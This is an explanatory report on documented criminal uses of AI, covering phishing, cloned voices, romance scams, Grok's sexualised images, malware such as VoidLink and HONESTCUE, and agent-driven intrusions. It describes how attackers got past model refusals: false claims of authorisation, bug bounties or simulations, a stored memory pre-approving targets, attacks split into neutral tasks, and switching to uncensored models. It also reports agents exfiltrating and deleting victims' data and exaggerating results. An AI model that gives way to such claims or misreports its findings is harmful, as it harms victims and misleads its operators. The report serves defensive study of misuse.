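He described the project as list "scrubbing", meaning the removal of dead addresses from a mailing list. Companies normally use a validation service for this. His system instead sent each address a real message disguised as a notice about a privacy policy or an account at a site called Tubely. If the message arrived, the system recorded the address as active, which made it more valuable for later campaigns. An invisible image in each e-mail tracked when the recipient opened it. The project supported tens of millions of records, including 20 million labelled as customers of BigBasket,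 an Indian grocery service.

When he asked whether this was legal, the model replied that BigBasket's customers had never signed up to Tubely, so a notice about their "account" implied a relationship that might not exist. It called the plan "phishing-adjacent". He disputed the legal point, and the model conceded part of it but still answered that US law prohibits deceptive headers.

Then he said, without offering proof, that Tubely had once had about 50 million users and that these were their addresses. The model reversed its assessment, accepted that the subject lines were accurate and wrote that "the ethical question evaporates". It also added its own explanation, that names such as BigBasket were only labels his team had attached to batches of exported data. Elsewhere in the logs, he described the same batches as separate audiences from other services.

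The claim had some basis, since Tubely was a real social site. Talos found the same company name in the site's registration records and behind the 2026 operation. But accounts from 2009 to 2011 describe Tubely as asking new users for their e-mail passwords and sending invitations to everyone in their address books, so even people whose addresses did come from the site may never have joined it.

The model could not verify the claim, as with the security tester described earlier, but this time it had evidence against it. If the claim was false, it worked as a very simple jailbreak, with no role-play or disguised wording. The model had objected to the plan but had not refused to help, so it is unclear whether it would have stopped helping if he had said nothing.

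The finished system worked badly. The signatures that prove where an e-mail comes from had a fault that persisted throughout the sessions, and Gmail began limiting the messages. The model spent much of its time repairing its own earlier changes. Still, Talos judged that the man was experienced with bulk e-mail but a weak programmer, and that AI greatly extended what he could do.

### Cloned voices and faked video

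Payment fraud often begins with a message that appears to come from a manager or supplier and asks an employee to transfer money. Employees have traditionally been told to confirm such requests by phone or video. Attackers can now fake those calls too, by training an AI program on recordings of someone's voice or face and having it produce new speech or pictures.

In the best-known case, in early 2024, a Hong Kong employee of the British engineering firm Arup received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the chief financial officer in London. He suspected phishing until he joined a video call with fake versions of the officer and several colleagues, which police believed the fraudsters had made from existing footage. He made 15 transfers worth about HK$200 million (US$25 million).

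Nobody has publicly established which programs the fraudsters used. They probably didn't need a jailbreak, because such programs are built to clone voices or swap faces. Some commercial services ask customers to confirm that the speaker has consented, but a fraudster can lie or run a freely available program instead.

The same technique works on families. AARP, an American organisation for older people, describes calls in which the caller uses a cloned voice to pose as a relative in trouble. They need only a short conversation, and a frightened listener may blame any oddity in the voice on the crisis or a bad line.

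For 2025, the FBI published separate figures on AI-related fraud for the first time. According to PPC Land, it received 22,364 AI-related complaints with $893 million in losses, out of about a million complaints and $20.9 billion in losses in total. The table compares losses in complaints that mentioned AI with FBI totals for the same kinds of crime.

| Kind of fraud | Losses in complaints mentioning AI | All reported losses | Share |
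|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632 million | $8.6 billion | 7% |
| Business e-mail compromise | $30 million | $3 billion | 1% |
| Romance | $19 million | $929 million | 2% |

The FBI calls payment fraud like the Arup theft "business e-mail compromise", though the criminals usually rely on a hacked or imitated e-mail account. One theft the size of Arup's would nearly equal all the AI-related losses in that category for 2025. Thefts this large seem to be rare, at least among those that American victims recognise and report.

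The FBI counts a complaint as AI-related only if it refers to AI. Someone who later learns that a video was fake may mention it, but a victim can't tell that a chatbot wrote an e-mail. The bureau says its figures may be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Some victims may also wrongly blame AI, and frauds that did involve AI might have succeeded without it.

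### Invented people in romance and investment scams

Romance and investment scams often overlap. In what researchers call romance-baiting, a stranger starts a friendly conversation online, spends weeks building a relationship and then recommends an investment that doesn't exist. AI can generate photographs of a nonexistent person and keep up the conversation in any language. It can also fake endorsements, and AARP describes investment scams that use fake endorsement videos.

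The conversations have so far required a lot of human work. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) describes compounds where trafficked or coerced workers each manage dozens of chats at once. Three people who had been forced to work in such compounds in Southeast Asia told Reuters they routinely used ChatGPT there. One of them, a Kenyan named Duncan Okindo, spent about four months in a compound on the Myanmar-Thailand border and was freed in April 2025. He said ChatGPT was the AI tool scammers used most.

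The workers used the chatbot to translate, play roles and answer their targets' questions believably. People dating across a language barrier make the same requests, so the workers would seldom have needed a jailbreak. OpenAI told Reuters that its models refuse requests that break its fraud rules and that its investigators cut off offenders. Investigators are more likely than refusals to stop this kind of fraud, because an account that courts dozens of people at once is far more suspicious than any single message it sends.

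*Love, Lies, and Language Models* also tested whether an LLM could replace the workers. Participants chatted with a human partner or an LLM posing as one, and the partner later made a request. Participants reported significantly more trust in the LLM, and 46% did what it asked, compared with 18% for the human partners. Agreeing to a request in an experiment is a much smaller step than handing over savings. But if the result holds up in real scams, operators could run many more conversations without holding anyone captive to write them.

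### Sexual images made without consent

An image model can turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a sexual picture that looks real. This used to require skill with editing software. The person shown has usually had no contact with the maker, and may suffer harassment or blackmail even if everybody knows the picture is fake.

Whether attackers need a jailbreak depends on the tool. Storm-2139 had to get past DALL-E's protections, whereas the altered models and "nudification" apps mentioned earlier produce such images on request.

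Grok became the most prominent example of a mainstream tool that made sexualised images of people on request. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X replied to women's photographs by telling Grok, which is built into the site, to show the women in less clothing. Grok often did, and posted the picture publicly in the same thread, where the woman and her followers could see it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. It is unclear from the estimate how many of the adults had consented, or how many of the original pictures were already sexual.

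X responded by restricting image generation to paying subscribers, and a few days later it announced that Grok would no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothes. The company could have set that limit before anyone misused the tool. X's new rule against jailbreaking didn't help, because these users weren't bypassing any restrictions.

Microsoft attributed thousands of images to Storm-2139, but that counts only what the company found from one network, so it isn't strictly comparable with an estimate of everything Grok produced. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that safeguards prevent a good deal of abuse even when a determined group can defeat them, because most people won't go to that much trouble. Storm-2139's customers had to find a seller and pay, whereas on X anyone with a passing impulse to humiliate a woman could act on it by typing one sentence.

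### Covert political content

Covert political campaigns deceive readers about who is speaking, for instance when a government agency poses as hundreds of private citizens. The text itself may be unremarkable. AI lets a small team write more posts, in better English or Spanish, and give each invented citizen a slightly different voice.

In August 2024, OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts belonging to an Iranian operation. Its members had used the chatbot to write long articles and short comments on subjects including the US presidential election. They published the articles on websites made to look like news outlets, and posted the comments from fake accounts, posing as Americans on both the left and the right. OpenAI found that most of the posts got few or no likes, shares or comments.

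The operation had little need for a jailbreak, because asking a chatbot for a paragraph in favour of a candidate is legitimate, and students and campaign volunteers do it every day. A filter that checks one request at a time cannot detect that the same customer is writing as a conservative in the morning and a progressive in the afternoon, but an investigator can find this by reviewing the whole account.

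Political content can also lure people to an unrelated product. The bulk mailer in Talos's logs wanted to promote a mobile game, and his model drafted a series of e-mails about the rivalry between two parties in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. The e-mails urged recipients to pick a side and claimed, without any basis, that one party had pulled ahead and that 12,000 people had already joined in. Only the last e-mail would have revealed the game. The logs don't show whether he sent them.

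## How have attackers used AI to write malware and attack chosen targets?

An intruder who wants a company's files or a ransom picks a target, finds a way in, writes or obtains tools, moves from the first computer to more valuable ones, and works out which data is worth stealing. Investigators have documented attackers using AI at each of these stages.

Most of the evidence comes from AI companies, which can examine the conversations of accounts they ban, and from security companies, which sometimes find servers that attackers have left open to the internet. This evidence leaves out attackers who made no mistakes.

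*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) matched the activity of accounts Anthropic had banned to a standard catalogue of attack techniques. The law firm Mishcon de Reya summarises the results in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Of 832 accounts banned between March 2025 and March 2026, 67.3% had used AI to make offensive tools such as malware, the most common use. This figure may overstate malware's share of all misuse, because a request for malware is easier to spot than a question about who works in a company's finance department.

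### Choosing a target and finding a way in

Government-backed hackers often use chatbots for research. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes how such groups used Gemini in late 2025. A North Korean group that poses as corporate recruiters looked up technical job roles and salaries at defence and security companies. A group based in China compiled details about specific people in Pakistan and soon afterwards attacked similar targets there.

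In the clearest case linking research to an attack, a group that Google has not identified used Gemini to look for e-mail addresses and account credentials, and shortly afterwards sent phishing messages to all of those accounts. The campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. Real recruiters and salespeople do the same research, so refusing such requests can't do much to prevent this stage of an attack.

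Attackers have also asked AI for help finding weaknesses. Another Chinese group, APT31, posed as a security researcher and had Gemini analyse the results of tests against specific American targets. A third, UNC795, used Gemini several days a week to fix code and do research, but Gemini did not comply when the group tried to build things that broke Google's rules. As of February 2026, Google had not seen any government-backed group gain abilities that fundamentally changed the threat.

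Some criminals take whatever they find open instead of choosing a target. The operator of Zerofot searched the internet for passwords and keys that organisations had exposed by accident. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing*, which covers research by the company Gambit Security, says the operator built the main scanner with two AI coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The instructions to Codex described the work as part of an authorised hacking contest. Between 5 April and 23 May 2026, Zerofot collected 2,975 working credentials from 1,742 computers. They included keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Gemini, the kind of access that criminals resell.

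Attackers have used AI companies' websites to spread malware. In December 2025, Google saw attackers get chatbots to write realistic instructions for fixing a common computer problem, with a harmful command as the solution. They published the conversations through the chatbots' sharing feature, so the instructions appeared on a well-known company's site, and bought advertisements that led people there. Anyone who followed the instructions on a Mac installed a program that steals browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and files. The attackers did this with ChatGPT, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok.

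### Writing the tools

The most impressive known example of AI-written malware is VoidLink, a framework for controlling Linux computers after a break-in, with more than 30 add-ons. The security company Check Point exposed it in January 2026 and at first thought a team had spent several months on it. But the developer had carelessly revealed the planning documents, and Check Point Research concludes from them in its *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) that one person made VoidLink with TRAE SOLO, a commercial AI coding tool from ByteDance.

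The developer wrote down goals and limits. An AI agent turned these into a plan with schedules, coding standards and tests, then wrote the program in stages while the developer reviewed each one. It produced more than 88,000 lines of code in under a week. Check Point says this would normally have taken three teams 30 weeks, but that is an estimate, because the three teams existed only in the agent's plan. The number of lines is also a poor measure of quality. Specialists mistook the program for a professional team's work, which is better evidence.

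VoidLink's developer already knew a great deal about security. Check Point found that most people on criminal forums still ask a model for malware as if typing into a search engine, and their results are much less sophisticated.

Nothing in the finished program revealed that AI had written it, so anyone who counts AI-written malware by examining samples will miss cases like this one. Signs of AI use were easier to find in COINBAIT, a set of fake web pages that imitated a cryptocurrency exchange. The pages contained wordy messages of the kind AI coding tools often add for developers, and loaded their pictures from Lovable, an AI service for building apps. Google thinks AI probably sped up their construction.

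### Malware that queries a model while it runs

Once finished, VoidLink and COINBAIT don't need AI to run, so existing copies could still work if ByteDance or Lovable closed the developer's account. A few other programs depend on AI during the attack because they send requests to a model.

Google found one of these, which it calls HONESTCUE, in September 2025. The program sends a fixed, built-in prompt to Gemini through the API, then compiles the source code Gemini returns and runs it in the computer's memory. That code downloads and starts another piece of malware. Antivirus programs often work by inspecting files, but this intermediate code is never saved as a file and isn't in the original program. Unlike PROMPTFLUX, an earlier program that used a model to rewrite itself, HONESTCUE stays unchanged and requests only the intermediate code.

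HONESTCUE doesn't need a jailbreak because it requests short programs that do things ordinary installers also do, and its prompts don't mention a victim or an attack. Google considers such a prompt unlikely to look malicious on its own.

Calling a model also makes the malware more fragile. HONESTCUE needs a working API key, which Google can cancel, and an internet connection that can reach Gemini. Google has not linked HONESTCUE to any known group of attackers. The company found many slightly different samples, all submitted to a malware-scanning website by one user, and suspects that a single person or small group was still testing the idea. HONESTCUE shows that the technique works, but there is no public evidence that it has done much damage.

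RAGE, which Gambit also examined, uses a model at a different point. It breaks into poorly protected servers and makes them mine cryptocurrency for its operator. While running, it queries a DeepSeek model, which generates advice for the operator on managing the hijacked machines. AI also appears to have written much of RAGE, so it can belong in both categories. But the DeepSeek model is less essential to the attack than a model that supplies missing code, because RAGE's operator could presumably keep mining without it.

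### Moving through a network and sorting the data

The first account an intruder breaks into often has few privileges. To get further, the intruder has to map the network and find passwords for more powerful accounts. An AI agent can do a lot of this slow work.

Gambit traced break-ins at six organisations in late June 2026 to a suspected operator of ransomware, malware that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for restoring them. The operator used Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to read the results of network scans and pick out the servers that controlled logins, stored files or held backups.

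The operator asked Claude which of one victim's databases mattered most. Claude ranked the live production database and the store of client documents highest. At the operator's request, it then made compressed copies of two databases, transferred one to the operator's machine and deleted that copy from the victim's server. The operator already had access to these systems, but Claude quickly judged which data mattered in an unfamiliar business, which might otherwise have taken a thief hours of reading.

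Claude's help had drawbacks for the attacker. At an Australian energy utility, Claude failed to change the firewall's settings directly, so it downloaded the configuration, edited it and uploaded the new version. The firewall then became unreachable, which was likely to alert the utility to the intrusion. Elsewhere, Claude left behind descriptions and labels that could reveal the attack.

In one of the intrusions, Claude refused to continue because the system was live and its owner had not confirmed any authorisation. The operator then opened a new session, claimed to have permission for a security test and made the same request, and Claude complied.

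### What attackers' chat logs show

In August 2026, Talos published a study of many such conversations. Nick Biasini of Talos explained in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* that AI coding tools keep records on the computers they run on, and that some attackers had accidentally put these records online. The records came from Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The bulk mailer described earlier appears in them.

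Logs like these can give unusually direct evidence of what an attacker asked for, how the model answered and which commands it ran. They don't show how common this activity is, and it isn't always clear from them whether the user was an attacker. One person's files described a real company's bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, and carefully listed which systems were off limits. Talos thought the person was probably a legitimate researcher.

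Finding AI on an attacker's computer doesn't prove that it helped with the crime. A Turkish-speaking operator took over file-sharing programs that had weak passwords and used them to mine cryptocurrency, with as many as 582 machines connected at once. The operator constantly used AI to manage servers, but none of the recovered conversations directly concerned the mining software.

In the logs Talos examined, people often got a model's help just by saying that they owned the equipment, or that the work was for a bug bounty or a "capture the flag" contest, in which players break into systems built for the purpose. Talos found no sophisticated jailbreaks. A Russian-speaking fraudster saved such a claim in the model's long-term memory, so every new session began with all targets already approved. The makers of a toolkit called Hephaestus divided attacks among more than a dozen specialised agents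 and described each task in neutral words, so no agent received anything resembling a complete attack. Talos found little or no sign that the models refused. The toolkit's operators broke into a series of organisations, mostly in Southeast Asia.

Models refused some requests. One declined to run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation, but in other conversations it guessed passwords after the same user said they owned the server. Another asked a would-be bug hunter for proof of permission, but sometimes complied when the user repeated that this was a bug bounty. A Spanish-speaking attacker switched to an uncensored model after a refusal, and the resulting agent copied one app's database of more than 1,300 users. Talos did not calculate a refusal rate, so its finding that guardrails gave little protection is a judgement based on individual cases. Biasini told Axios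 that he had hoped for more protection, but that the models are "in a tough spot" because they have to support professional security testers.

### The televisions and the 9,180 hosts

One of the least skilled people in the logs wanted a tool for distributed denial-of-service attacks, which take a website offline by flooding it with traffic from many devices. They told the model that they were testing a home network's defences. The model responded with some questions about the targets and then built the tool.

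Soon the operator was complaining that bots weren't connecting properly, and the conversation turned to Android televisions. As more devices connected, the model began to object, more and more strongly. The operator insisted that these were virtual machines (simulated computers) and that the traffic was simulated. By then the model had already delivered the basic tool, but the operator understood little of the code and had to argue with the model again for every repair. Talos concluded that the operator seemed to control nearly 2,000 televisions, but it did not report any attack carried out with them.

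A French-speaking operator got further by using AI to exploit React2Shell, a serious flaw in software that many websites use, which was disclosed in late 2025. The operator had AI gather the public research on the flaw and expand published demonstration code into an automated system for stealing passwords, keys and source code. Axios reports that this person scanned 9,180 internet-connected hosts and took data from 54 of them, about 0.6%.

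Both numbers are inexact. The 9,180 is the length of a target list that Talos recovered, and the 54 comes from the names of files containing stolen data. According to the operator's notes, the original list had 90 million web addresses, so the success rate among all the addresses scanned may have been far below 0.6%. A low rate matters little to the attacker when scanning takes so little effort. Each success can also lead to others, since a stolen key may give access to a company's cloud account or source code repository. The operator had already collected 138 working configurations for sending bulk e-mail, according to the same notes.

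No conversation from this case survives, so nobody can tell whether the model ever objected. The files show that the operator had approved 121 types of command in advance, which let the agent work with few interruptions.

Talos thinks what AI adds depends largely on an attacker's existing skill. Novices can build something that works, but they can't direct the model well enough to improve it. One user with limited programming experience had AI try about 1.9 million passwords on a website, and none worked. Experienced attackers built systems such as Hephaestus, which can carry out an attack from initial research to lasting access without a human operator.

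Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) seems to conflict with this finding. According to CyberScoop's summary, AI has removed the skill advantage that state-sponsored hackers once had over lone criminals. Anthropic's cases include a group of Chinese undergraduates who ran an "exploit foundry", as well as a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations. The two findings are compatible if AI mainly replaces colleagues. A capable individual can then do what used to take a team, while someone who can't tell a good result from a bad one still gets stuck.

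### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an attack in which AI did most of the work. The company detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into "a handful" of them.

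The operators chose the targets and built a system that split each attack into small jobs for several copies of Claude Code. Each job looked routine by itself, much as in Hephaestus. The operators also told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences.

Anthropic estimates that AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent between one and four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit for it and using it to get in. A person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and a person took five to twenty minutes to decide what to keep. People also decided whether to use stolen credentials to go deeper into a network.

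Claude often exaggerated its results. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its output. Anthropic regards this as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The report drew considerable scepticism. The AI researcher Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence, according to The Stack. That accusation about motive doesn't bear on whether the attack happened. Other critics complained that the report gave defenders little they could use. This is more serious, because the technical traces that help defenders recognise an attacker would also have let outsiders check Anthropic's account.

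Several outlets reported doubts about how autonomous the operation was, including Ars Technica in *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), heise online in *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* and Live Science in *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*. Anthropic bases its estimate on the volume, speed and pattern of requests, which at times reached several operations per second. That is faster than a person can type, but conventional scanning software has long worked at such speeds, and the group relied mostly on standard open-source tools.

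The percentage also depends on how much weight each action gets. If all actions count equally, a routine scan counts as much as the decision to attack a government agency. Anthropic's evidence makes it credible that Claude carried out most of the steps, but it is weaker support for the company's statement that the attack ran largely "without human intervention", because people chose the victims and approved each escalation.

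### Mexican government networks and the Aur0ra ransomware

In February 2026, Bloomberg reported on another case that Gambit had investigated, in which an unidentified attacker used Claude against several Mexican government bodies for about a month, starting in December 2025. According to Gambit, the attacker took about 150 gigabytes of data, including taxpayer and voter records. Claude warned at first that the requests looked malicious but eventually carried them out. Anthropic banned the accounts involved. Some of the government bodies said they had found no sign of a break-in, so the extent of the theft is disputed.

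The intrusions by Aur0ra, a ransomware gang that appeared in April 2026, are better documented because the gang accidentally left a server open to the internet. Gambit found 28 chat sessions on the server, running from 8 April to 21 May, with an agent in Cursor, a coding assistant owned by SpaceX. Satter (2026) reviewed part of the data for Reuters and identified six of the victims in *Russian-Speaking Cybercriminals Used SpaceX's Cursor AI Tool to Hack Seven Firms*. The six included the Belgian cleaning-products maker Christeyns, the German garage-door manufacturer Teckentrup, and a Scottish agency that inspects helicopter landing sites.

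The gang told the agent that the hacking was part of a simulation, and the agent then carried out hundreds of malicious operations. Some requests were plain, such as "Find any working passwords".

*Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* (Coker, 2026) reports that the gang supplied the initial access to each network, giving the agent stolen credentials or an existing route in. The agent, which ran on a Claude Sonnet model, then scanned for computers, worked out what each account could do and tried known ways of gaining more control. Most of its commands failed at first. After several rounds of changes, some succeeded, while others produced only a report of what the agent had tried. Coker counts ten victims up to 26 May, while Satter counts seven firms.

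Sophos later studied other traces of the gang's work with Cursor that it had recovered in late August. Markovic (2026), in *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work*, reports that the agents gained administrative control of some victims' domains, the systems that manage an organisation's Windows computers and accounts. Three of those victims later appeared on the site where Aur0ra publishes stolen data. People still carried out the initial break-ins and released the ransomware. The gang used Anthropic's models almost exclusively while it was building tools, then added models from Cursor, xAI and the Chinese company Moonshot as it moved on to intrusions.

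CloudSEK's *Caught in 4K* adds evidence that the gang got paid, including its negotiations with a victim and a ransom payment that investigators traced into a laundering network. According to UltraViolet Cyber, CloudSEK counted more than 20 victim organisations in nine countries between April and July, and the gang controlled the domain at 17 of them. Adding these victims to Gambit's could count some twice, because Markovic notes that both companies apparently worked from the same exposed server. The figure of 17 also doesn't show how many of those takeovers depended on the agent.

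### Cases from autumn 2026

In *3AM Hits European Schools*, which the security company Bitdefender published on 3 November, Baciu describes another ransomware case. Some parts of the attacks, which used the 3AM ransomware, show signs of a human operator, and others show signs of an AI agent working in a loop. Bitdefender had not investigated such a combination before.

People did much less of the work in a campaign against online retailers. Sela (2026), in *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company*, reconstructed the campaign for Gambit from the attacker's server. The operator, who wrote in Chinese, used three open-source programs that direct AI models. One searched websites for weaknesses, another tried to break in, and the third coordinated the campaign. Between 10 and 15 September, the operator launched 105 attacks, and the agents compromised at least 27 companies to some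 degree. Successful break-ins usually took less than a day.

Gambit found at least 600,000 unexpired payment-card records taken from two companies, and code that steals card details on the websites of five companies. The victims included a large American airline and a Fortune 500 hospitality company, though Sela reports only "some level of access" for the airline and the hospitality company.

The agents in this case found their own way in, choosing a different route for nearly every victim, whereas people had supplied the access in Aur0ra's intrusions. The operator typed 1,951 prompts over 260 sessions, or only a few short instructions per target. The retailers' public websites were probably easier for an agent to attack unaided than the inside of a corporate network, so comparing the two cases doesn't show how much agents improved between spring and autumn.

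The $25 is the average model cost of 101 completed scans, from the operator's own accounts. Individual scans cost from about $3 to $79. This is the cost of attacking a company, whether or not the attack succeeds. If about one attack in four succeeds, as in the five days in September, each compromised company would cost roughly $100 in model use. This estimate is rough because scanning was only one part of the campaign and Gambit could examine only 48 of the 105 attacks.

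Safeguards in newer models changed which model the operator used but did not end the campaign. The coordinating program ran on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, because newer ones had refused the operator's requests. The operator used open-weight models from DeepSeek and the GLM family for scanning and breaking in.

Sela's evidence varies in strength. Gambit found stolen data on the server and saw the card-stealing code on live websites, but for some victims it relied on the agents' own logs. Agents can invent successes, as Claude did in the espionage campaign. Gambit says it verified a substantial part of the logs and found them accurate, and it calls the report interim. It also found that in some of the break-ins, the agents deleted company data by following the attacker's instructions for removing traces.

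## How much has AI changed cybercrime so far?

These attackers used AI at nearly every stage of an intrusion, but a collection of cases can't show how common such attacks are, or how many would have happened without AI. Academics who read criminals' forums have found that AI had changed little by the end of 2025, while security companies and AI developers report rapid growth. These findings can both be right. Through 2025, AI seems mainly to have made existing crimes cheaper to commit, especially those that need a lot of text. The agents of 2026 can do much more for an attacker, but nobody has measured how much extra crime has resulted.

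### What forum members wrote about AI

The most thorough sceptical study is *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* by Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026). They searched for AI terms in CrimeBB, a Cambridge University archive of more than 100 million posts from hacking and cybercrime forums and chat channels. They kept the 97,895 matching threads that began between November 2022 and 10 December 2025. Some of these threads have little to do with AI, because the search terms included ordinary words such as "model" and "prompt".

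Two readers closely read 3,203 of the threads. They chose 300 at random and another 300 spread across different topics. A language model picked the other 2,603 because they seemed to be about AI-assisted coding. About a fifth of the model's choices were irrelevant. On their own, the rest would have made coding look like the main use of AI, but the readers found more common uses in the other two samples that the model had missed.

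Forum members talked about criminal AI products such as WormGPT much more than they used them. They asked for free access, speculated about the future of hacking, and posted chats in which a bot discussed illegal subjects in general terms. People who wanted working code reported that only an expert could get it. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners succeeded with these products. Interest declined from early 2024, and members turned to jailbreaking mainstream models.

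By the end of 2024, many cybercrime forum members were complaining that jailbreaks were hard to find and usually worked for only a few days or a week. In 2023, Shen and colleagues had found public prompts that still worked after more than 240 days. The complaints are impressions, not tests, but they suggest that developers now block jailbreaks much faster. Some members switched to open-weight models to avoid this problem, but those models were slower and less capable. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards do hinder beginners, and their conclusion is more credible because they are openly critical of the AI industry.

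The members who benefited most from AI coding tools already knew how to program. They used chatbots instead of search engines and reference sheets, often for their day jobs or hobbies. When one member posted a way to disguise malware using DeepSeek, another joked that an analyst given such code could finish a day's work in an hour. The researchers saw no credible account of anyone using AI to find a new vulnerability.

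Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) studied more than 160 forum conversations from a seven-month period, using data from a security company's platform. Hughes and colleagues see that study as supporting theirs, because the forum members in it also concentrated on mainstream tools and had very little success with criminal AI products.

### Why easier coding may not matter much

Hughes and colleagues argue that AI could make coding much easier without changing cybercrime much, because most cybercrime requires little coding. In the 1980s and early 1990s, intruders often wrote their own tools. Skilled programmers later began selling tools, then found that buyers needed help using them and that renting out a finished service was more profitable. A beginner today can download a free script or pay someone to knock a website offline. People who can't program are usually better off with a script that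 has worked for others than with new code containing errors they can't find.

The skill barrier to cybercrime had fallen long before ChatGPT. Criminals who want to expand their operations have more trouble with administration, such as managing customers, avoiding bans and turning stolen assets into cash. AI might help with that work, but Hughes and colleagues found almost no discussion of AI agents doing it. They also think people overrate chatbots as hacking teachers, because newcomers join forums partly for company and status.

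RUSI's *Beyond the Hype*, an August 2026 commentary from a British defence think tank, makes a similar argument about ransomware. Gangs made it a major business in the late 2010s by attacking organisations instead of individuals, dividing the work among specialists and taking payment in cryptocurrency, though many of their techniques were nearly a decade old. Gangs also have plenty of victims already. After the Cl0p gang used one software flaw to take data relating to more than a thousand victims, it showed signs of struggling to manage so many. An AI that finds more flaws might therefore not lead to many more ransoms.

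This argument works best for crimes that already have good ready-made tools. A script can exploit only the flaws its author had in mind, and somebody still has to adapt the attack to an unfamiliar network. Agents can do some of that adapting, and they save labour as well as skill. If Cl0p had too many victims to handle, it could have used an agent to sort the stolen data, as the ransomware operator used Claude to rank a victim's databases.

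### Where criminals have adopted AI

The clearest uptake of AI was in businesses that already relied on automation and made very little from each attempt. One example is spam websites, which people fill with cheap text to rank well on Google and earn money from advertisements. Forum members complained that they were losing visitors to chatbots and Google's AI summaries. They responded by using LLMs to produce more pages, which adds to the glut and further reduces what each page earns.

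Some were also trying to influence what chatbots recommend. One member claimed to own more than 30% of the sources a chatbot used to answer questions in one niche, but had gained no extra visitors. Others generated e-books to sell. Such schemes often brought in only a few hundred dollars a week and still took a lot of copying, pasting and editing.

People who run networks of fake social media accounts used AI to make the accounts look less automated. Platforms detect such accounts partly by their repeated wording and regular timing, so varied text helps. Operators still had to introduce the varied text slowly to avoid bans.

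In romance scams, AI helped some scammers talk to more victims and helped others deceive a few victims more convincingly. One member described answering messages in a cloned voice and, in rare cases, making live video calls with a fake face. But members also thought they were losing lonely people to chatbots, and that chatbots were making the remaining victims more suspicious. Some advised charging more for conversations with a real person.

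In 2023, a seller offered sexual images of any woman for $1 each, or $75 for 90. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking such prices over time as a rough measure of whether safeguards work, because it would be hard to sell a service that anyone can get free from a mainstream chatbot.

### The reports of rapid growth

Security companies describe a faster change. *AI-driven cybercrime moves into operational mainstream* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Flashpoint tracked more than 22 million "illicit discussions" involving criminal AI toolkits. This figure isn't comparable to the number of threads in the Cambridge sample, because one thread can contain hundreds of posts and Flashpoint also monitors messaging apps. Neither figure measures how many crimes were committed. Most of the Cambridge discussion of criminal AI products came from people who wanted free access or were just curious, and some of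 the discussions Flashpoint tracked probably did too.

In June 2026, Cynthia Kaiser of the security company Halcyon described a surge in AI crime tools for sale on the dark web (Muncaster, 2026, *Infosecurity Europe*). The surge could reflect more demand, or just more sellers trying the same idea. In research from November, Check Point made the stronger claim that criminals now run attack campaigns with autonomous agents (Mousicos, 2026, *AI is Handling Cyber Attacks for Criminals*). The September campaign against online retailers supports this claim for at least one operator.

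Some industry research is closer to the academics' view. *AI-as-a-service* (Sandle, 2026) reports on threat intelligence from October suggesting that criminals mostly share prompts, tools and access to expand existing kinds of fraud, and seldom build sophisticated AI themselves.

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures from a developer. Guru and colleagues gave each of 832 banned accounts a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's intentions and skill, how much the model could help, and the actual or potential harm. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56% between the first and second halves of the year to March 2026. Users also shifted somewhat from building malware to working inside networks they had already entered. But only 54 of the 832 (6.5%) used Claude to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network.

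The rise in risk scores is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic studied only accounts it had enough detail about, and it acknowledges that better detection may explain part of the increase. The score also includes potential harm, so it can rise even if the number of victims doesn't. The rise does show that the people Anthropic caught were asking for more dangerous help, which fits the intrusions that investigators uncovered over the same months.

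The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* is more cautious than most of the companies, concluding that AI is contributing to the speed and scale of attacks but that its effect on their frequency is unknown. According to the report, AI has very likely contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes. The report describes AI's contribution to the theft of data and passwords as limited and probably secondary to other factors, although some attackers would probably not have acted without AI. More recorded attacks could also mean that defenders have become better at noticing them.

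That edition, published in February 2026, said that nobody had reported a general-purpose AI system carrying out a real attack from start to finish. The retailer campaign later that year came much closer to this.

### What each kind of evidence leaves out

Much of the disagreement arises because the sources cover different people. Hughes and colleagues studied forums that anyone can join, where state-backed hackers, invitation-only groups and people who work alone are largely missing. The Chinese group that used Claude for espionage in 2025 could therefore have been as successful as Anthropic reported without leaving any trace in CrimeBB.

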